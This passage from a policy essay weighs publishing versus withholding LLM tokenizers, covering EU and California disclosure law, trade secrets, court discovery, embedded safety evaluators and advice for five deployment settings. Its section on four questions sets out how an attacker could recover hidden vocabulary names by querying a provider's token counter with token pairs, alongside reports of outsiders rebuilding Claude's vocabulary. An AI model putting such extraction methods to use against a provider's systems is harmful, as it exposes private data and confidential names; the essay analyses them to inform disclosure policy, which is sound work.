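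Text that a developer used only to train the tokenizer might not appear in the summary, because the Commission defines the scope as all stages of model training, "from pre-training to post-training", and does not mention the tokenizer. So the published vocabulary could contain a forum's usernames even if the summary correctly omitted the forum.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to publish a summary for new models since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models released earlier. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are older models, so the estimates from their merge lists may remain the more detailed public account of the languages in their training data for some time.

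The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, and that many developers had published only scant summaries or none. A developer that ignores a request can receive a second one, then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

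The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the developer used a particular work, so a copyright owner who doubts a summary has to find evidence elsewhere.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since January 2022 that Californians can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the training data on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which may be a range), and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. They must also describe how they cleaned or processed the data, but they don't have to give the share of each language or publish a tokenizer.

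Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that laws requiring developers to disclose training data won't make them accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind their systems stay hidden. Publishing merge lists has the same weakness. An investigator can estimate from one that 57% of a tokenizer's training text was code, but can't tell why the developer chose that share or which code it rejected.

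xAI sued California at the end of December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and that forcing it to publish this information would take its property without compensation and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally and had not shown that the law would force it to reveal them. This was a preliminary ruling, so it didn't settle whether a more specific claim could succeed.

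The vagueness of the law helped California here. A duty to publish exact shares would give a developer a stronger argument.

### When a data mix is a trade secret

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. EU law has a similar definition. Both generally allow reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it was made.

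The exact mix of data used to train a model can easily meet the definition of a trade secret, because it is costly to find and developers can restrict who sees it.

The data mix used to train a published tokenizer is a much weaker candidate for trade secret protection. Anyone can download the files and estimate the shares of the major languages with a published method. A developer could argue that information only a specialist can compute isn't "readily" available, but that argument was stronger before Hayase and colleagues described the method in 2024. Their estimates for the tokenizers they analysed are now public too, so a developer could hardly claim that those figures are secret.

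The developer would lose trade secret protection only for what the files reveal. Llama's merge list is a poor guide to the mix of data Meta trained the model on, so publishing such a file wouldn't reveal the exact proportions in a model's training data. It also wouldn't reveal the developer's filters or the names of its datasets, except where a token reveals one.

California's definition of a trade secret omits the condition that others can't readily find the information, although someone accused of stealing a secret can argue in defence that it was readily available. A developer could therefore have slightly more room to claim a secret under California law, but not once the information is generally known.

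A developer that withholds its tokenizer is in a better legal position, but the protection is limited. Trade secret law prohibits theft and breaches of confidence, but it allows a rival to work out the same information independently. The outsiders who rebuilt much of Claude's vocabulary used a service that Anthropic offers to any customer. A provider can forbid reverse engineering in its terms of service and sue a customer who breaks them, but that wouldn't make published results secret again.

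### Openness standards

Some voluntary standards go further than the law. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the model's parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The code must include supporting libraries, and the definition lists tokenizers as an example.

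It's less clear whether this covers the vocabulary and merge list, which are data produced by training rather than code, but in practice a developer would have to include them for the model to run. The data information requirement matters more to an auditor, because rebuilding an equivalent system requires knowing how the developer mixed the data. A developer that meets the definition would therefore disclose most of what outsiders now estimate.

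The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest class requires the model's architecture, final parameters and documentation. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data. The framework's list of components has no separate entry for the tokenizer. A developer can reach the lowest class without publishing its training data, but outsiders could use the tokenizer to learn more about that data.

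Closed developers have little reason to follow either standard, but the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them too. It rates companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM's score shows that a company can sell AI models and still disclose a lot, though IBM competes less directly for the strongest model than OpenAI or Google does.

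### Evidence from court cases

A copyright owner who sues in the United States can obtain evidence that a developer would not publish. In a process called discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. If these contain trade secrets, the judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see them and how.

Several authors who sued OpenAI agreed with the company in 2024 that their lawyers and experts could inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. The *New York Times*, which also sued OpenAI, searched the training data on machines that OpenAI provided. Its lawyers told the court in November 2024 that their team had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI engineers had then accidentally erased some of the results.

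Discovery can also show how a developer obtained a work. When authors sued Anthropic, the evidence showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Even a perfect test on a tokenizer could not have shown where those copies came from. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle the case for $1.5 billion.

This access is expensive, and the protective order usually stops the experts from telling the public what they found. A customer who wants to know how well a model covers Hungarian, or a researcher studying bias, has no grounds to sue and so can't get this access.

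A claimant also needs some evidence to get that far. US courts dismiss complaints that don't state plausible facts. EU law lets a court order a company to produce evidence about a suspected infringement, but the claimant must first present the reasonably available evidence that supports the claim.

A current EU case illustrates this problem. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and a Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), issued in November 2026, concluded that the questions about training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The opinion advises the Court but doesn't bind it.

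A tokenizer test might give a claimant some of this missing evidence. Like Company could in principle have tried one, since Gemini probably uses the tokenizer that Google published with Gemma 3. But nobody has shown that the tests work on Hungarian news articles, and a positive result would only give the company a reason to ask for Google's records.

### Direct disclosure or inference

If developers published the mix of data used to train each model, outsiders would have little need to estimate it from a tokenizer. The published figures would describe the model's training data rather than the tokenizer's, and could include small languages, for which the estimates are poor. Developers could then also keep their tokenizers private, along with any names or internal codes in the vocabulary.

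A disclosure duty could have made it unnecessary to compare tokenizers to identify the model behind Cursor's Composer 2. Under the EU template, a developer that modifies another general-purpose model must name the original if it was already on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines generally apply this duty when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Cursor says the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total training computing, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base. If both models were on the EU market, Cursor would probably have had to name Kimi K2.5 in a public summary.

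Disclosure alone may be unreliable because developers write the summaries themselves. Some may make mistakes, and a developer with something to hide has a reason to be vague. An outsider can check a summary against an estimate computed from the merge list, without the developer's cooperation.

This is a weak check on the current summaries, though, because they contain little that an estimate could contradict. Suppose a developer writes that its data covers "a wide range of languages", and the merge list suggests that 95% of the tokenizer's training text was English. The description may be misleading, but it isn't clearly false.

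Exact shares for the model's data would not solve this either, because the tokenizer can be trained on a different mix, as Llama's probably was. A gap between the two mixes would be a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that anyone had made a false statement.

A regulator could make the check much stronger by requiring developers to publish the merge list and disclose the tokenizer's training mix separately, so that both describe the same text. If a developer reported 10% code and the estimate was 57%, the gap would be far larger than the method's usual errors. A false figure for a major language would be just as easy to catch, but one for a language with a 0.1% share would not.

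Checking the model's own data mix would still require the developer's records or the training data itself. The AI Office can already request such information under confidentiality, and an expert in a lawsuit can inspect it under a protective order. Some developers also give outside evaluators access voluntarily.

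## How the setting should decide between publishing and withholding

### What the researchers recommend

The researchers who did most to show what tokenizers leak disagree about what developers should do with the files. Hayase and colleagues call their method an attack, but they hope it will let outsiders audit training data for safety, copyright problems and bias. The evidence best supports auditing for bias, and only for major languages. Outsiders can't identify a copyrighted book from merge order, and the share of French or code in a tokenizer's training text is weak evidence of whether a model is safe.

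Sawada and Goyal advise developers not to rely on the merge list once a model is in use, because it exposes training data. They concede that this makes models less transparent and exempt settings where transparency takes priority, but they don't say which settings those are. They also treat using a merge list and publishing one as a single decision. A company with a closed model can keep its merge list private and still use it to split text on its own servers. It would need a different encoder only if it wanted customers to run the tokenizer themselves without seeing the merge order.

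*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* calls the leak a critical privacy threat. In their ethics section, Tong and colleagues consider developers, the people whose data they use, and attackers. They leave out customers and copyright owners, although they mention lawsuits elsewhere as a reason to test large datasets. Whether the leak is a threat depends on whose text it exposes. If a developer copied a forum's posts without permission, a positive test harms the developer and helps the forum. If the text is a clinic's letters, the same result could harm the patients.

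Tong and colleagues also suggest that developers measure the leak before they publish a tokenizer. A developer can do this much more accurately than an outsider because it has the real training text. It can retrain the tokenizer without one source and compare the vocabularies. Because BPE produces the same vocabulary each time it is trained on the same text, any difference comes from removing that source.

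### What security theory adds

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and users must be able to change it. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to software and distrust designs that are safe only while they stay secret.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits the parts of a tokenizer that record design decisions, such as the splitting rules. It also implies that a safety filter is badly designed if it fails once attackers know the vocabulary. But it doesn't justify publishing the vocabulary and merge list. The secret here is the training text, and BPE computes both files from it, so publishing them is like publishing a number calculated from a cipher's key. A developer also can't change the text it has already used, as users can replace a stolen key. Following the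 principle means training the tokenizer on public text, so that the published files don't depend on the secret.

The legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a more flexible approach in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Swire compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases. The last column of this table applies them to tokenizers.

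| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Example from tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open source | A checksum for the file |
| High | Low | Military | A secret project name in the vocabulary |
| High | High | Information sharing | A list of faulty tokens |
| Low | Low | Public domain | A rule that splits numbers into digits |

A developer can't always make these choices separately, because one vocabulary file may contain both the project name and the faulty tokens.

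Swire also explains when hiding a defence works. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but later ones learn where it is. Hiding works best when the first attack usually fails, attacks are few, attackers learn little from them and don't share what they learn, and the defender can change the defence. By most of these measures, Claude's vocabulary is hard to hide. Customers can query Anthropic's token counter thousands of times a minute, an answer can confirm a token, and the people who rebuilt the vocabulary shared their tools. Anthropic changed its defence by replacing the tokenizer, but that helped for only a few months.

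Swire's account of how disclosure helps defenders fits less well. It works for flaws that defenders can repair once they know about them, such as faulty tokens. A developer can't take back what a published tokenizer reveals about training data, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. It can only build the next tokenizer differently. Also, the people who benefit from the disclosure may be the developer's opponents, such as an author who finds evidence of copying.

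The debate about open-weight models produced another test. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the risk that matters is marginal risk, which is what releasing a model adds to the risk already posed by closed models or a web search. In their six-step method, an analyst identifies the threat, measures the existing risk, examines existing defences, looks for evidence that release would increase the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties.

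This test suits tokenizers best, since so much about them leaks anyway. It should also apply to the benefits of publishing. If an auditor can already measure how many tokens each language takes with a token counter, a merge list adds nothing to that measurement. One weakness of the test is that every leak makes the next disclosure look harmless, which a developer could use to excuse carelessness with other people's data.

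### Four questions

Together, these ideas suggest four questions for a developer or regulator:

1. What would publication add to what attackers can already learn?
2. Whom would that knowledge harm?
3. Which checks would become impossible if the developer withheld the files?
4. Could a few auditors with restricted access do those checks instead?

If a closed model has a token counter, attackers can already use it to confirm a string they suspect is in the vocabulary, so publishing the tokenizer reveals little more about that string. Publication reveals more about strings they haven't thought to test, such as the code name of an unannounced product, because they can read them in the file instead of having to search with the counter.

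An attacker may be able to narrow that search by trying every pair of known tokens, because BPE makes each new token from two existing ones. The 36,495 tokens that a developer found in Claude Sonnet 4's vocabulary form about 1.3 billion ordered pairs. At the counter's highest limit of 20,000 requests a minute, checking them all would take about 46 days, or less if each request tested several pairs. This assumes that the tokenizer uses ordinary BPE and that both halves of the hidden name are already known. Anthropic could notice the traffic and block it. Withholding the file therefore makes unknown names slower to find, but doesn't guarantee they stay secret.

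The kind of harm matters as much as the amount. A leaked name can harm a patient or an employee who had no say in how the developer used the data and gained nothing from it. That harm should count for more than the loss of some of the developer's lead to a rival who learns its data mix.

### Restricted access in autumn 2026

Two leading developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators work with confidential information. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information", so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI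 Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

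These arrangements are meant to assess the risks of powerful models, not to find copyrighted books, neglected languages or billing errors. METR's access at Anthropic could plausibly include the merge list or the mix of training data, since Anthropic says it shares training information with evaluators instead of the public. But there is no public sign that any assessor has audited a tokenizer or a data mix for either company. At OpenAI, access to the training data would matter more than access to the tokenizer, which outsiders already have.

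METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, shows what an auditor might be allowed to publish. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose this and to identify conclusions that depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. An exact data mix could count as such information. An auditor might then be free to report that a developer neglected Hungarian, but not how much Hungarian text it used.

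Evaluators with restricted access can still disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Such conclusions are harder for anyone else to check. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, but Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that commercial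 sensitivity may justify keeping material from the public, but not from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra objects more generally to relying on evaluators' private judgment. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so companies make few precise claims that an auditor could verify. Hiding evidence also makes it harder to develop standards.

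This objection is weaker for tokenizers, because the tests are already public. Two auditors who run the same test on the same file with the same settings should get the same result. But the error rates of the dataset tests on commercial tokenizers are still unknown. An auditor inside a company could measure them by comparing the test results with the real list of sites, and publish only those rates. Restricted access would then supplement publication, because authors and regulators could interpret results from that company's published tokenizers much better.

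Independence and security are harder to arrange. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better. A tokenizer audit would at least require little computing power, since the published tests take hours on ordinary computers.

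Attackers can also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. An auditor who examines a tokenizer on the developer's own machines avoids creating another copy for attackers to steal.

The verdicts below for five settings are original analysis, not published findings.

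### Open-weight models: publish the files

The developer of an open-weight model should publish the complete tokenizer with a signed checksum. Everyone who runs the model needs the vocabulary, so giving access only to a few auditors isn't enough. Anyone with the weights can also look for faulty tokens and study the model's output for signs of its training data. The merge list lets them estimate the major languages in the tokenizer's training text more accurately, and the vocabulary adds some evidence about particular datasets. But publication also lets outsiders report faults, detect altered copies and trace products built on the model.

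Publication is permanent, so the developer should check the tokenizer for personal names and internal codes before training the model, while tokens are still easy to remove.

Users of future models may not need the merge order to split text, because a developer could train its model from the start with an encoder that uses only the vocabulary. Such a developer would have little technical reason to release the merge order, but it should then publish the language shares directly, because outsiders would lose their best way to estimate them. For existing models, the drop in translation quality that Sawada and Goyal measured is a reason to keep the merge list.

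### Paid services with closed models: publish in most cases

This is the closest decision of the five. Customers could recount the tokens in their prompts independently, and outsiders could search the vocabulary for spam or evidence of copying. Attackers can already find most of the common tokens through a token counter. A rival would mainly gain precise estimates of the tokenizer's training mix, which may differ from the model's. OpenAI has published its tokenizers for years and still makes some of the strongest models, so the commercial harm is probably bearable.

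The decision changes if the tokenizer was trained on private text. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's own products among the company's sources of training data. If a developer trained a tokenizer on customers' conversations, the vocabulary could include the name of a secret project. Developers should leave such text out of the tokenizer's training sample, or withhold the tokenizer if they have already used it.

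A provider can compromise by offering a service like Google's, which shows customers how it splits any text they submit. An auditor could use it to check a suspicious phrase without receiving the whole vocabulary. The provider should omit or randomise the token IDs to keep the merge order hidden.

The case against publishing is that the public may gain less than rivals do. A token counter is enough to predict costs and compare languages, and customers can't recount the tokens in hidden reasoning even with the full tokenizer. The dataset tests have unknown error rates on commercial tokenizers, which matters more to an author preparing a lawsuit than to a competitor looking for ideas. These arguments would probably justify withholding if providers charged per character and independent auditors could inspect the training data, but neither is normal practice today.

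### Hospital or company records: keep them out of the tokenizer

Suppose a hospital group trains its own tokenizer on letters and clinical notes. The name of a doctor who has signed 60,000 letters could become a token, and so could the name of an unannounced drug trial. Most patients' names would be too rare, but in a small collection, an unusual surname repeated throughout one patient's long file could become a token.

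The hospital can avoid this by not training the tokenizer on its records. If it adapts an existing open-weight model, it will normally keep that model's vocabulary. If it builds a new model, it can train the tokenizer on published medical papers, which contain most of the same technical terms. In both cases it can publish the tokenizer without exposing its patients, although the model itself may still reveal something about them. The same applies to a company's contracts or source code.

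If a tokenizer trained on the records already exists, the hospital should keep it private. It should also withhold exact token counts, which outsiders could use to test suspected names. An auditor bound by confidentiality could train a second tokenizer without the records and list the tokens missing from it.

Withholding a tokenizer could also protect an organisation that used patient records without permission, and the patients might never find out. Publishing it would rarely help them, because the dataset tests require a copy of the text and one person's file is usually too small to detect. The institution that holds the records has a better chance, because it can plant random strings in dummy records in advance. A regulator can later ask a developer whether its vocabulary contains those strings, but someone must first suspect misuse.

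### Public-sector systems: publish, and ask for it in the contract

Public services best fit Sawada and Goyal's exception for transparency, because a person who applies for a state benefit can't apply to a competitor instead. If an agency's assistant used GPT-4o's tokenizer and limited applications to 10,000 tokens, a Telugu speaker could provide only about half as much information as an English speaker, judging by OpenAI's sample text. A token counter would be enough to reveal this, but with the full tokenizer files, universities and journalists could also check them for spam or tampering without the agency's permission.

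An agency that buys access to a closed model can't publish the vendor's tokenizer files, so it should ask vendors to publish them when it invites bids. It will have less bargaining power after it signs a contract. If no suitable vendor agrees, the agency should at least require the vendor to provide a public token counter and give an independent auditor access to the files. If the agency trains a tokenizer itself, it should keep citizens' case files out of the training data.

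Requiring vendors to publish their tokenizers could exclude the vendor with the best model, and citizens would then get worse answers. Testing the answers in each language is also a better measure of the service's quality than counting tokens. The agency should therefore give credit for publication when it compares bids rather than require it, and should test the answers whether or not the tokenizer is public.

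### Models used only inside their developer: withhold the files and admit auditors

Hiding a tokenizer works best when outsiders can't use the model. They have no token counter to query and no bills to study, so they would learn more from publication than in any other setting. A new vocabulary could also reveal which languages or products the developer is preparing for. No customer needs the file to check a price, so the developer can reasonably withhold it unless the tokenizer is already public.

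Auditors should still be able to inspect a withheld file. Before the audit starts, they and the developer should agree which results can be published, such as rounded language shares or how many websites on an agreed list the developer used. The developer should also publish the file's checksum so that, in a dispute, a court could confirm that the developer had handed over the same file the auditors examined.

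The main problem with this verdict, as Byrne's request shows, is that the public, and even a parliament, may have to trust a small group of evaluators whose evidence the developer can redact. That is a serious objection to secrecy about dangerous capabilities, but publishing the tokenizer would do little to answer it, because a merge list can't show how much AI is speeding up a company's research. If the developer later sells access to the model, it should reconsider, since customers will then have bills to check and attackers can study the token counts.
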